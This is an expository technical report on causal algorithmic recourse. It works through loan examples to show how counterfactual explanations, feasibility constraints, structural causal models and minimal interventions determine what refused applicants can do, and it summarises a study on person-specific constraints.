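# Algorithmic recourse under causal constraints: finding sequences of actions that reach a goal

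## Refused decisions, counterfactual explanations and causal models

Algorithmic recourse is the study of what a person can do to reverse an unfavourable decision that an automated system has made about them. Lenders, employers, insurers and public agencies use statistical models to accept or refuse people, and courts use them in decisions about bail. The standard example is a loan. In *A survey of algorithmic recourse*, Karimi, Schölkopf and colleagues (2020) describe a 28-year-old software engineer who wants to know why her bank refused her a mortgage and what she can do to get it later. *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) starts with a homeowner who wants to renovate and has the same two questions.

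Explaining why a bank refused an applicant requires knowing how its model turns the applicant's details into a decision. Advising the applicant on what to do also requires knowing how those details affect one another. A person who earns more usually saves more, and a person who takes a degree is several years older at the end of it. Early methods took their advice directly from the explanation. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, argued that this can fail, and proposed treating each recommended action as an intervention in a causal model of the applicant's circumstances.

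### The nearest counterfactual explanation

A person's features, such as salary, age or number of credit cards, form a list $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$. A decision model is a function $h$ that takes such a list and returns 1 (accept) or 0 (refuse). The person's current features are the factual features, $x^F$, and for anyone who needs recourse $h(x^F) = 0$. Most work also assumes that $h$ is fixed, so that the bank does not change its model while the applicant improves her finances. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (2026) still uses this set-up.

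Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, were looking for a kind of explanation that a company could give without disclosing how its model works. Theirs tells an applicant that the bank refused her because she earns 30,000 pounds, and that at 45,000 it would have lent. Such a counterfactual explanation names some features, gives them new values, holds every other feature constant and reports the decision that the model would then return. Many changes would turn a refusal into an acceptance, so the usual choice is the smallest. In the notation of Karimi and his co-authors, the nearest counterfactual explanation solves

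$$x^{\text{CFE}} \in \arg\min_{x} \; \text{dist}(x, x^F) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x) \neq h(x^F), \;\; x \in \mathcal{P}.$$

Here $\text{dist}$ measures the distance between two lists of features, and $\mathcal{P}$ is an optional set of plausible lists, which excludes combinations that no real person has.

Wachter and colleagues themselves wrote the problem in a softer form that suits the standard optimisers of machine learning. For a model $f$ that returns a score, and a target score $y'$, they looked for the features $x'$ that solve

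$$\arg\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda \, (f(x') - y')^2 + d(x^F, x').$$

The squared term penalises missing the target, and the second term penalises moving far from the present features. The optimiser solves for $x'$, raises the weight $\lambda$, and repeats until the score is close enough to the target. For the distance they suggested adding up the changes in all features after dividing each by that feature's median absolute deviation, which is a measure of how widely the feature varies between people:

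$$d(x^F, x') = \sum_k \frac{|x^F_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}.$$

A change of 1,000 then counts for little in a feature that varies by tens of thousands. This distance also tends to favour answers that alter only one or two features, and such answers are easier to state in a sentence.

In a trial on law students, they trained a small neural network to predict first-year grades from earlier grades, law school entrance exam score and race, then asked what changes would give each student an average prediction. For one black student with an exam score of 28, the answer was a score of 33.5 and being white. This is valuable evidence about the model because it exposes a dependence on race, but the student cannot act on it.

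Wachter and colleagues knew that their method treats features as independent of one another, and they gave two reasons for this choice. A refused applicant may want to check her file for mistakes, and it is reasonable to treat mistakes in different entries as independent. Accurate causal models are also hard to build and harder to explain to the public. These are good reasons when the aim is to check or contest a decision. But their third aim was to tell people what they could change to get a better result next time, and that advice relies on the features actually being independent, which they may not be.

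### Feasible actions

Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2018), in *Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification*, took up the problem of advice that nobody can follow. They defined recourse as a person's ability to obtain the desired outcome from a fixed model, and replaced the search for a nearby list of features with a search for a cheap action. An action $a$ is a list of changes, one per feature, and the problem becomes

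$$\min_{a} \; \text{cost}(a; x^F) \quad \text{subject to} \quad h(x^F + a) = 1, \;\; a \in A(x^F).$$

The set $A(x^F)$ contains the actions that are feasible for this person. An immutable feature such as age cannot be changed by any action. A conditionally immutable feature can change only in some circumstances. For example, a person can gain a doctorate but cannot lose one. The number of credit cards can go from five to three, but it must stay a whole number.

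In "Actionable Recourse in Linear Classification", Ustun, Spangher and Liu give a method for linear classifiers, which compare a weighted sum of the features with a threshold. Once the possible changes are laid out on a grid, a standard solver either finds the easiest feasible action or proves that none exists. The proof matters as much as the action, because a search without one can miss an action that exists. In one experiment they trained credit models on records of 30,000 people, varying a penalty that pushes the model to use fewer features. Prediction error hardly changed, but while every refused person had some way to be accepted when the penalty was small, more and more people had none as it grew. They traced the loss to one feature, whether the person had ever defaulted on a loan, and noted that a developer could replace it with whether the person had defaulted recently.

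Feasibility is different from plausibility, which the set $\mathcal{P}$ represents. In their survey, Karimi and colleagues describe a doctoral student from the Middle East who is refused a US visa. Many otherwise similar students from other countries get one, so the alternative profile is plausible, but the student cannot change his birthplace. Karimi and colleagues also sort features into three groups: actionable, such as a bank balance; mutable but not actionable, such as a credit score; and immutable, such as a birthplace. People cannot set their credit score directly, but it rises when they pay their debts on time.

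The credit score does not fit the formula of Ustun and colleagues. In $x^F + a$, a feature changes only if the person changes it, so a feature that the person cannot act on stays fixed. To let it change in response to other features, the method needs an account of which features affect which. Ustun and colleagues came close to this problem when they warned that a person may carry out the recommended changes and still be unsuccessful, having unknowingly altered a feature that the recommendation did not list. They were considering a notice that leaves features out, but the same thing can happen with a complete notice if one of the recommended changes itself alters another feature.

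### Structural causal models

The usual way to write down such an account is a structural causal model. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020), in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*, define it by four parts: the variables that the model explains, the background variables that it leaves unexplained, a function for each explained variable, and a probability distribution over the background variables. In recourse the explained variables are the person's features and the background variables are usually called noise terms. Each feature gets its value from an equation of the form

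$$X_i := f_i(\text{pa}_i, U_i),$$

where $\text{pa}_i$ stands for the parents of $X_i$, meaning the other features that directly cause it, and $U_i$ is its noise term. "Noise" is a slightly misleading word. In an equation for a bank balance it covers whatever affects the balance apart from the listed causes, such as rent, thrift or a legacy from an aunt, and these are facts about the person even if no one has recorded them.

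The sign $:=$ means that the right-hand side determines the left, but not the reverse. Ordinary algebra cannot express this. Pearl (2018) remarks in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* that a few decades ago scientists could not write an equation for the obvious fact that mud does not cause rain.

A causal graph shows the same structure without the formulas. It has a node for each feature and an arrow from each parent to the feature it causes. A feature's descendants are all the features reachable from it by following arrows forwards, so they include its indirect effects. Most work on recourse assumes that the graph has no loops. One can then compute the features in order, causes before effects, and a full set of noise values determines every feature exactly.

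Another common assumption is that no hidden cause affects two features, or formally that the noise terms are independent of one another. Karimi and colleagues make this assumption, which they call causal sufficiency. It fails if, for example, rich parents both help their children get well-paid jobs and give them money, but the model omits parental wealth. Salary and balance will then rise and fall together partly because parental wealth affects both, and anyone who fits the equation for balance to bank records will overstate the effect of a pay rise on balance.

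### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels, which can be illustrated with a bank's loan applicants. An associational question is about how variables occur together, such as what balance applicants with a salary of 100,000 dollars usually have. It is written as the ordinary conditional probability $P(y \mid x)$. An interventional question is about what would happen if something were changed, such as what balances applicants would have if an outside force set all their salaries to 100,000. Pearl writes this as $P(y \mid do(x))$. A counterfactual question is about a case whose facts are already known. Given that an applicant earns 75,000 and has 25,000 in the bank, what would she have in the bank if she earned 100,000? This is written as $P(y_x \mid x', y')$, where the subscript $x$ is the imagined change and $x'$ and $y'$ are the known facts.

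The answers can differ greatly, as a worked example in Bareinboim and colleagues shows. In an invented population, a quarter of the people are naturally resistant to a disease, and only resistant people have high blood pressure. Doctors can see a patient's blood pressure but not their resistance, and they usually give a drug to patients with high blood pressure. The drug helps resistant patients and harms everyone else.

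- Among patients who took the drug 74% survive, against 32% of those who did not.
- If everyone had to take it, 25% would survive; if no one could, 40% would.
- Of the patients who went without the drug and died, about 2% would have lived had they taken it.

The drug looks good in the records because doctors mostly gave it to people who were likely to live anyway. The 2% is so far below the 25% because an untreated patient who died probably had no resistance, and the drug would not have saved such a patient.

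Recourse usually needs a counterfactual answer, since the applicant wants to know what will happen to her and not to the average customer. Her present features carry information about her own noise terms, much as the deaths did about resistance. Karimi and colleagues point out that the same calculation shows what would have happened had she acted differently and what will happen if she acts now, provided that the laws relating the features stay the same in the meantime.

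Bareinboim and colleagues prove that, for almost every structural causal model, information from a lower level of the causal hierarchy leaves questions at a higher level undetermined. A bank with millions of customer records therefore cannot compute causal recourse from those records alone. Someone must also supply the causal graph and often the form of the equations.

### States, actions and the loan example

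This report also uses terms from planning, the branch of computing that deals with sequences of steps. A state assigns a value to every feature. An action is something the person does, and a transition is the resulting move from one state to the next. *Consequence-aware Sequential Counterfactual Generation* (2021) defines an action as a function that takes the current state and a chosen value and returns a new state. The action changes one feature directly, such as education, and may change others as a consequence, such as age. The goal set contains every permitted state in which the decision is favourable, and a path is a sequence of states that starts at the present one and reaches the goal set through permitted transitions. Dasgupta (2025), in *Generating Causally Compliant Counterfactual Explanations using ASP*, searches for such paths, with causal rules restricting the changes along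 the way.

The example that Karimi and colleagues use to introduce causal recourse has only two features. An applicant has an annual salary $X_1$ of 75,000 dollars and a bank balance $X_2$ of 25,000. The bank lends if

$$X_1 + 5 X_2 \geq 225{,}000.$$

Her score is 75,000 plus 125,000, which makes 200,000, so she is 25,000 short. A dollar in the bank counts five times as much as a dollar of salary, and she can close the gap with either feature alone:

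| State | Salary | Balance | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present | 75,000 | 25,000 | 200,000 | refuse |
| Explanation by salary | 100,000 | 25,000 | 225,000 | lend |
| Explanation by balance | 75,000 | 30,000 | 225,000 | lend |

The first explanation requires a third more salary, and the second requires a fifth more savings. Which is nearer depends on how distance is measured. Under the weighted distance of Wachter and colleagues, the salary change measures 25,000 divided by the spread of salaries, and the balance change measures 5,000 divided by the spread of balances. The salary explanation is therefore nearer only if salaries vary more than five times as widely as balances. Combinations of the two changes also reach the threshold, but none is closer than the nearer of these two explanations. Both features are actionable, so the feasibility constraints of Ustun and colleagues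 rule out neither explanation.

What the table leaves out is the causal model. In the example people save three tenths of their salary, give or take their other circumstances:

$$X_1 := U_1, \qquad X_2 := 0.3\,X_1 + U_2.$$

The graph has a single arrow, from salary to balance. Putting money in the bank therefore doesn't change the salary, which is consistent with the last row of the table. The row above it, however, pairs a salary of 100,000 with an unchanged balance, even though a change in salary would affect the balance.

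## Actions as interventions, and the changes they cause downstream

Calculating what her balance would be at the higher salary requires a rule for how an action changes a causal model. The usual rule is the hard intervention, written $do(X_i := a_i)$, which replaces the equation for the feature $X_i$ with the constant $a_i$ and leaves all other equations unchanged. In the graph, this removes every arrow into $X_i$, because its usual causes no longer affect it, but keeps every arrow out of it.

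Kaddour, Lynch and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Machine Learning*, give the example of an espresso machine with a barometer on its boiler. The reading is normally a good guide to the pressure, but if someone breaks the barometer and forces it to zero, the pressure stays the same. The intervention removes the arrow from pressure to reading in the causal graph, which has no arrow from reading to pressure.

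### One applicant's state after an intervention

An intervention alone describes what would happen across a population. To find out what would happen to one applicant, Karimi and colleagues use Pearl's three-step procedure. The steps below apply it to the loan example, with a raise to 85,000 dollars.

1. Abduction: use her present features to work out her noise terms. The salary equation gives $U_1 = 75{,}000$, and the balance equation gives $U_2 = 25{,}000 - 0.3 \times 75{,}000 = 2{,}500$.
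2. Action: replace the equation for each feature she acts on. Here $X_1 := U_1$ becomes $X_1 := 85{,}000$.
3. Prediction: compute every feature again, causes before effects, with the noise terms from the first step. Her balance becomes $0.3 \times 85{,}000 + 2{,}500 = 28{,}000$.

The result is her structural counterfactual, a salary of 85,000 and a balance of 28,000. Her score is 85,000 plus 140,000, which is the 225,000 that the bank requires. Each extra dollar of salary adds one point directly and 1.5 points through her savings, so a raise of 10,000 dollars adds the 25,000 points she needed. In the counterfactual explanation, the necessary raise was 25,000 dollars.

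Abduction makes the answer specific to the applicant. In the population that Karimi and colleagues simulate for this example, the noise in the balance has a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 2,500. If everyone in that population earned 85,000, the average balance would be 25,500 and only about one person in six would qualify. This applicant would qualify because she already has 2,500 more in the bank than her salary predicts.

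Her noise terms have exact values here because the equations are invertible, meaning that each full set of features corresponds to only one set of noise values. Without that property, abduction gives a probability distribution over the noise terms, and the prediction is a distribution too.

The answer also depends on how the noise enters the equations. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a textbook on machine learning, defines a counterfactual by these three steps, so a different model of the noise gives a different counterfactual. Suppose the noise in the balance is multiplicative instead of additive, so $X_2 := 0.3\,X_1 U_2$. The applicant's present features fit this equation equally well, with $U_2$ at about 1.11. Her balance is then always a third of her salary, and a raise of 9,375 is enough. The difference is small here, but a wrong causal model can lead to recommendations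 that cost too much or do not work, as *Algorithmic recourse under imperfect causal knowledge* (2020) points out.

Prediction also reuses the applicant's old noise terms for the future. Plečko, Wang and Bareinboim (2026) object to this in *Causal Algorithmic Recourse*. They give the example of a student who fails an exam, goes to office hours and retakes it two weeks later. Her ability is probably the same, but her sleep and stress may not be. The applicant's 2,500 dollars likewise reflects rent and other circumstances that could change before she reapplies.

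### A formula for every feature

Karimi and colleagues mostly work with additive noise, where each equation has the form $X_i := f_i(\text{pa}_i) + U_i$. The noise then cancels when one subtracts the present value of a feature from its new value, and a single formula replaces the three steps:

$$x_i^{\text{SCF}} = \begin{cases} x_i^F + \delta_i & \text{if } i \in I, \\ x_i^F + f_i(\text{pa}_i^{\text{SCF}}) - f_i(\text{pa}_i^F) & \text{if } i \notin I. \end{cases}$$

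$I$ is the set of features the person acts on, and $\delta_i$ is the change she makes to feature $i$. The superscript $F$ marks present values, and SCF marks values in the structural counterfactual. A feature she acts on takes the value she sets. Any other feature changes only by the effect of changes in its parents, so it keeps its present value if they have not changed. For the balance, the second line gives 25,000 plus 25,500 minus 22,500, which is 28,000 again.

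The noise terms have dropped out of the formula, but it still contains the functions $f_i$, so we have to know or estimate how strongly salary affects savings.

### Interventions that leave the usual causes in place

A hard intervention is a poor description of some actions. Suppose the applicant borrows money from her family and puts it in the bank. She has acted on her balance, but she has no reason to stop saving three tenths of her salary, and it would be bad advice to tell her to. Karimi and colleagues model this as an additive intervention, which adds an amount to a feature and leaves its equation in force:

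$$x_i^{\text{SCF}} = [i \in I]\,\delta_i + x_i^F + f_i(\text{pa}_i^{\text{SCF}}) - f_i(\text{pa}_i^F).$$

The bracket equals 1 if she acts on the feature and 0 if she does not. Such an action is also called a soft intervention, a term Kaddour and colleagues use for any intervention after which the feature can still depend on other variables.

If she acts on her balance alone, the two kinds of intervention give the same result. They differ when the causes of her balance change too. Say she gets a raise of 5,000 and borrows 2,500 from her family. A hard intervention fixes her balance at 27,500, which cancels the 1,500 she would have saved from the raise. Her score is 217,500 and the bank refuses her. An additive intervention adds the 2,500 to her balance and keeps those savings. Her balance is then 29,000, her score is exactly 225,000, and the bank lends to her.

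Sometimes a person can choose between a hard and an additive intervention. Farmers who move a crop uphill can let the temperature fall or hold it constant with a greenhouse. Other actions allow only one type. A dose of insulin is additive because it adds to what is already in the patient's blood without switching off the body's own regulation, while an amputation is a hard intervention. Karimi and colleagues conclude that the modeller has to choose the type for each feature, based on what the feature means, before searching for a recommendation.

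### One act, several features

So far, each action has changed one feature directly. *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons* (Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan, 2019) shows how easily this assumption fails. It describes a lender whose model uses income and length of employment, and an applicant who could qualify with either 5,000 dollars more income or six more months in the job. The applicant could increase their income by changing employer, asking for a raise or working longer hours.

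If he moves to a better-paid job, his income rises but his length of employment resets to zero, so he may still not qualify. If he stays and waits for a raise, both features increase, and a smaller raise than the explanation specified is enough. If the raise would take six months of gruelling work, he may as well just wait, since six more months in the job would qualify him without the raise.

Changing jobs directly alters both income and length of employment. Income does not cause length of employment, so the model needs a joint intervention such as $do(\text{income} := a, \text{length of employment} := 0)$. In the causal literature this is called a fat-hand intervention, after a hand too big to press only one key. Choosing a new site for a rice paddy is another example, because it changes altitude, sunlight and rainfall together. Karimi and colleagues acknowledged such acts but left them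 to later work, and their method assumes that each action corresponds to an intervention on one feature. A formula that contains only $do(\text{income} := a)$ therefore does not specify which real act it stands for, and the acts can have different results.

### Turning an explanation into an instruction

Earlier recourse methods found a nearby accepted state and told the person to make the changes that separate it from her own. In causal terms this is a set of hard interventions, one for each feature that the explanation changes:

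$$A^{\text{CFE}} = do(\{X_i := x_i^F + \delta_i^*\}_{i \in I}), \qquad \delta^* = x^{\text{CFE}} - x^F.$$

Karimi and colleagues prove that, in general, this action leads to the state in the explanation if and only if the features acted on have no descendants. The proof follows from the update formula, with the features divided into three groups: those she acts on, those downstream of them that she does not act on, and the rest. The first group takes the values in the explanation. The third group does not change, because none of its causes has changed, and the explanation leaves it unchanged too. If the second group is empty, every feature therefore matches the explanation. Otherwise, some feature in that group has a parent with a new value and will generally change, although its value in the explanation is unchanged.

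"In general" is needed because there are exceptions. An equation can have a flat stretch, where a change in the cause has no effect. In the simulated loan data in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, savings rise with income only above a certain income level, so an increase that leaves someone below that level doesn't change their savings. Karimi and colleagues set such cases aside as rare.

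They present their result as a condition for guaranteed recourse, but the "only if" half of the proof concerns the state and not the decision. A person can miss the state in the explanation and still get the loan. The applicant who follows the salary explanation and earns 100,000 does exactly that:

| What she does | Salary | Balance | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise to 85,000 | 85,000 | 28,000 | 225,000 | lend |
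| Raise to 100,000 | 100,000 | 32,500 | 262,500 | lend |
| Raise to 100,000 and hold the balance at 25,000 | 100,000 | 25,000 | 225,000 | lend |

In the second row, she exceeds the threshold by 37,500 points. The advice works, but it requires a salary 15,000 dollars higher than she needed. Only the third row matches the explanation, and she would have to get rid of the 7,500 dollars she would otherwise have saved to reach it.

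If an action leads to a different state from the one recommended, it may also fail to produce the desired decision. In Karimi and colleagues' other example, an agricultural team wants a better yield from its rice paddy, and the main thing it can choose is the paddy's location. A counterfactual explanation might recommend a higher site with every other feature the same. But if each 100 metres of altitude lowers the temperature by a degree, the new site will also be colder, and the predicted yield may not improve. Karimi and colleagues give no formula for the yield, so this is only a possibility.

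Plečko and colleagues supply an example with numbers. A bank there lends if income minus spending is at least 1, in some standard unit, and each extra unit of income raises spending by $\alpha$. An applicant has an income of 1 and spending of 0.5, and can act only on income. An explanation that holds spending fixed tells her to earn another 0.5. In fact a raise of $\delta$ widens the gap between income and spending by only $(1-\alpha)\delta$, so the smallest raise that works is

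$$\delta_{\min} = \frac{1}{2(1-\alpha)} \quad \text{for } \alpha < 1.$$

If she spends half of any extra income, she needs a raise of 1, twice what the explanation specified. If $\alpha$ is 1 or more, no raise is enough.

In both loan examples, the bank's score is $w_1 X_1 + w_2 X_2$, with $w_1$ positive, and each unit of $X_1$ adds $\alpha$ to $X_2$. An explanation that changes only $X_1$ implies a gain of $w_1$ points per unit, but the true gain is $w_1 + \alpha w_2$. In the savings example, the downstream change raises the score, so the true gain is $1 + 0.3 \times 5 = 2.5$ and the applicant is told to do more than she needs to. In the spending example, the downstream change lowers the score, so the true gain is only $1 - \alpha$ and she may still be refused the loan after following the advice.

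Explanations can still be used as instructions in two ways, but Karimi and colleagues find both unsatisfactory. One is to recommend changes only to features without descendants. In the loan example, this leaves only the bank balance and rules out a raise or a second job. The other is to hold the descendants in place, as in the third row of the table. This may be impossible, and otherwise it takes effort. A farmer who wants the old temperature at the new altitude has to pay for a greenhouse. A method that measures cost by how far the features move records no cost for the greenhouse, since the temperature has not changed.

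### The minimal-intervention problem

Karimi and colleagues instead search over actions, and use the causal model to work out where each one leads:

$$\begin{aligned} A^* \in \arg\min_{A} \;\; & \text{cost}(A; x^F) \\ \text{subject to} \;\; & h(x^{\text{SCF}}) \neq h(x^F), \\ & x^{\text{SCF}} = \mathbb{F}_A(\mathbb{F}^{-1}(x^F)), \\ & x^{\text{SCF}} \in \mathcal{P}, \quad A \in \mathcal{F}. \end{aligned}$$

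The third line is the three-step procedure in symbols. $\mathbb{F}$ stands for the equations that turn noise terms into features, so $\mathbb{F}^{-1}(x^F)$ is abduction, and $\mathbb{F}_A$ is the same set of equations after the action. $\mathcal{F}$ is the set of feasible actions and $\mathcal{P}$ the set of plausible states. With additive noise, one can replace the third line with the update formula and use existing solvers for counterfactual explanations. Karimi and colleagues adapted one that treats the task as a logical satisfiability problem.

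They also prove that the minimal intervention never costs more than an explanation-based action that is feasible and achieves recourse. This follows because the minimal intervention has the lowest cost in a set that also contains the explanation-based action. The proof holds only if the explanation-based action works when someone carries it out, but the theorem as written requires only a favourable decision in the state that the explanation describes. That weaker condition admits actions that fail, and these can have arbitrarily low cost. In the spending example with $\alpha = 0.5$, the explanation-based action meets the condition but fails at a cost of 0.5, while the lowest-cost action that works costs 1.

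In their experiments, Karimi and colleagues measured effort by dividing each change that the person makes by the range of that feature in the data and adding up the results. They did not count downstream changes. By this measure, the 10,000-dollar raise in the loan example takes about half as much effort as the best explanation-based action, putting 5,000 dollars in the bank. The raise moves the applicant further from her present state because both features change, but she only has to make one of the changes herself.

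They then used four features from a German credit dataset: gender, age, amount of credit and repayment period. In their graph, gender and age affect the amount, and the amount affects the period. They estimated the equations by linear regression. The model classed one customer as risky, a 32-year-old man who wanted 1,938 dollars over 24 months. Under the older method, he would have had to wait six years. The minimal intervention was to wait one year and ask for 800 dollars less, which would also shorten the repayment period to 22 months. This required 42 percent less effort than the older method's recommendation.

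That 42 percent depends heavily on the cost formula. By these figures, giving up 800 dollars of credit counts the same as waiting about two and a half years, but this equivalence comes from the ranges in the dataset, not from the customer. In addition, age has descendants in this graph, so a man who waited six years would not in general end up in the state the explanation describes.

Across 50 refused people, actions from the older methods cost on average 39 percent more than minimal interventions when the decision model was a logistic regression, and 65 percent more when it was a decision tree. The spread was 24 percentage points for the first figure and 8 for the second. These first demonstrations of the idea used one small dataset and a causal model that Karimi and colleagues had fitted themselves, and nobody carried out the plans. They show that the saving can be large when the causal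 model is right.

### What a person can change, directly or indirectly

Each of the three classes of feature (actionable, mutable but non-actionable, and immutable) puts a different constraint on the search.

An actionable feature can belong to the set $I$ of features that the person acts on. A mutable but non-actionable feature cannot, but it can still change when its causes do. For example, the German customer could not choose his repayment period, but it fell when he asked for less money. An immutable feature cannot belong to $I$ either, and neither can any of its ancestors, because acting on an ancestor would alter the immutable feature. Karimi and colleagues give the example that anyone who treats race as immutable must also treat birthplace as immutable.

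Classifying a feature requires a judgement about the world, and researchers do not always agree. In the German credit demonstration, age was actionable as long as it only increased, since a person can wait. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* treats age as something no applicant can act on.

Even an actionable feature may be open to change only on certain conditions. Karimi and colleagues distinguish four kinds:

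- The feature's present value can matter. Someone aged 40 can become 41 but not 39.
- The present value of another feature can matter, as when a person on a temporary visa cannot apply for credit.
- The feature's own value after the action can matter. A surgeon may operate on a patient's heart only if continued smoking will not undo the result.
- Another feature's value after the action can matter, as when the operation has to wait until medication has brought the patient's blood pressure under control.

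The last of these is really about order, and a set of simultaneous interventions has no order.

All such conditions restrict the action, so they are part of feasibility. Plausibility restricts the resulting state. Karimi and colleagues' survey identifies three versions of plausibility. The weakest requires every feature to stay within its permitted range. A second requires the whole state to be reasonably common in the data, and a third requires it to match or lie close to a real example. Rule-based methods instead require the state to satisfy a set of causal rules.

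For the student who was refused a visa, the state was plausible, but no feasible action could reach it. Conversely, a person may take only feasible steps and end up with a combination of features that hardly anyone has. The decision model was then trained on few similar cases, so its prediction is less reliable.

### Constraints that differ from person to person

Most methods use the same set of actionable features for everybody. But an applicant with a fixed public-sector salary cannot raise her income, and one who needs the full price of a car cannot ask for a smaller loan. *From Universal to Individualized Actionability* (April 2026) examines how causal recourse changes when each person sets her own limits.

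The researchers put two kinds of limit into the minimal-intervention problem. A hard constraint removes a feature from the set that the person may act on. A soft constraint leaves it available but makes it more expensive. (These terms have nothing to do with hard and soft interventions.) Before seeing any recommendation, a person would sort the features into possible and impossible, and could also rank the possible ones or score them by difficulty. A formula turns the score $s$ that person $u$ gives to feature $i$ into a weight on the cost of changing it. Rearranged, it is

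$$w_{u,i} = w^{\min} + (w^{\max} - w^{\min}) \left( \frac{s_{u,i} - 1}{s_u^{\max} - 1} \right)^{\alpha}.$$

The easiest feature gets the smallest weight and the hardest gets the largest. The exponent $\alpha$ (unrelated to the one in the spending example) controls how the weights rise in between. They rise evenly if $\alpha = 1$, and mostly towards the hard end if $\alpha > 1$.

Most of the experiments used simulated loan applicants with known causal equations and four actionable features: income, savings, loan size and loan duration. The rest used Give Me Some Credit, a dataset of real borrowers whose causal equations are unknown. No real applicants took part, and the researchers drew the preferences at random, so the study measures how the method responds to constraints but cannot show which constraints people have.

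They compared two solvers. The first was an exhaustive search that used the true equations, tried a grid of values for each feature and rejected every implausible state. The second, iCARMA, was a pair of neural networks trained to produce recommendations quickly. One network chose which features to change, and the other chose the size of each change. Instead of the true equations, iCARMA used a third network that had learned to approximate them from the causal graph and the data. It penalized implausible states instead of rejecting them. A state counted as plausible if it was at least as likely, given the data, as the person's present state.

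The table gives the percentage of refused applicants for whom each solver found a recommendation that led to acceptance, and the percentage for whom the networks' recommendation led to a plausible state. The last column omits the search because all its recommendations were plausible by design.

| Features each person could change | Accepted, search | Accepted, networks | Plausible, networks |
|---|---|---|---|
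| 4 | 95.9 | 99.9 | 88.6 |
| 3 | 79.6 | 99.5 | 68.9 |
| 2 | 53.9 | 99.1 | 48.1 |
| 1 | 22.0 | 83.6 | 25.8 |

Almost every applicant had a way to be accepted when all four features were available, but with only one available, the search could help fewer than a quarter of them. The networks still found actions for most applicants, but those actions usually led to an unlikely state.

The plausibility requirement accounts for most of the loss. Without it, the search succeeded for 87.6 percent of people who could change one feature and 99.4 percent of those who could change two. But only a quarter of the resulting states were plausible, and with one feature the average cost rose from 0.077 to 0.135. People with few options can usually still reach acceptance by pushing one feature to an unusual value. The plausibility test is also strict. Someone with a very typical profile fails it by moving to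 a slightly less typical one, so the search's 22 percent probably underestimates how many people have a realistic option.

The search's average cost rose only slightly as the constraints tightened, from 0.057 to 0.077. This is limited reassurance because the average covers only recommendations that worked, which excludes people who had no option at all.

The search also succeeded more often when the features people could change tended to be upstream in the causal graph. In the simulated data, income affects savings, and the size of a loan affects its duration. Among people who could change two features, the search succeeded for 59.7 percent when those features tended to be income and loan size. It succeeded for 46.7 percent, at a higher average cost, when they tended to be savings and duration. The loan example would lead one to expect this, since a raise there helps both directly and through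 its effect on savings.

Soft constraints did less damage. The search succeeded as often as before, since a preference penalizes some actions but rules none out. For the networks, however, respecting preferences made results less plausible. Without preferences, the networks told 85 percent of people to change a feature they least wanted to change. With rankings and evenly rising weights, that fell to 3 percent, but the share of plausible results also fell, from 89 to 53 percent. The search, which had to keep its results plausible, still recommended a least-wanted change to 44 percent of people, down from 61. Such a recommendation is useless to anyone who ranks a feature last because she cannot change it at all, and an interface that collects only rankings cannot distinguish her from someone who would merely prefer not to change it.

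The researchers could use only the networks on the real borrowers. Random hard constraints lowered the success rate from 88 to 75 percent, a bigger drop than for the simulated applicants (99.9 to 96.3 percent). Plausibility dropped from 96 to 89 percent, less than in the simulation (89 to 60 percent). Rankings alone barely affected the success rate.

A last experiment looked at fairness between groups. The researchers assigned race to the simulated applicants at random, independently of every other feature, and let each applicant change only two features. Under one profile these were mostly income and savings, and under the other mostly the size and duration of the loan. When 90 percent of white applicants and 5 percent of the others got the first profile, the cost and plausibility of the recommendations differed by race. The researchers had built that difference into the simulation, so it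 is not evidence about real lenders. But an audit that assumed everyone had the same four options would have found no racial gap. Even without personal constraints, women received costlier and less plausible recommendations than men, and under the race-linked constraints, women who were not white fared worst.

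## When a state is consistent with a causal model

Whether a recommended state makes causal sense can mean three different things, and a state may pass one test and fail another.

- A state is reachable if some permitted intervention takes this person to it while her noise terms stay the same.
- It is causally consistent, as rule-based methods use the phrase, if it satisfies every rule in a list, such as "anyone without debt has a good credit score".
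- It is typical if a fair number of real people have similar features.

Of the three tests, only reachability depends on the person. *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), a review of the field, treats similarity to the data and consistency with causal relations as separate requirements, each with its own term in the objective that a search minimises.

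### Reachable states and typical states

*On Data Manifolds Entailed by Structural Causal Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Karimi and colleagues, 2023) works out how the reachable states relate to the typical ones. A data manifold is a surface, usually curved, that the data lie on or near. For one person and one choice of features to act on, the reachable states also form a surface. If the equations are smooth and each set of feature values determines the noise terms exactly, this surface has one dimension for each feature acted on.

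In the loan example, an applicant who acts only on her salary can reach only the states on the line

$$\text{balance} = 0.3 \times \text{salary} + 2{,}500,$$

where the 2,500 dollars is her own noise term. If she can set both features, she can reach every combination of salary and balance. That includes the counterfactual explanation, which paired a salary of 100,000 with a balance of 25,000. Reachability therefore excludes very little until someone has settled which features she may act on.

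Typicality depends on how common a state is in the whole population, regardless of the applicant's noise term. In the population that Karimi and colleagues simulated, people who earn $100,000 have an average bank balance of $30,000, with a standard deviation of $2,500. About one in 44 of them has $25,000 or less. The state in the explanation is therefore uncommon but does occur, although a raise alone cannot take this applicant there. If she instead inherited $35,000, she would have a salary of $75,000 and a balance of $60,000. That state is reachable but very atypical, because the balance is 15 standard deviations above the average for her salary.

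Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues argue that typicality is still evidence about what people can do. People change jobs and habits all the time, so a dataset is a snapshot of a population in which many interventions have already happened. If almost nobody has the features that an intervention would produce, the intervention may be unrealistic. This argument seems right for changes that people have long had reason to make, but it is weaker for new opportunities, such as a training grant that a government introduced last month.

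Their method for recourse uses both tests. It searches only among reachable states, and it measures the distance to each one along the shortest route through other reachable states. Routes through sparsely populated regions count as longer, because the method multiplies the length of each small step by

$$(\alpha \, p(x) + \beta)^{-1/d}.$$

Here $p(x)$ is the density of the population at that point, $d$ is the number of features, and the modeller chooses the positive constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$.

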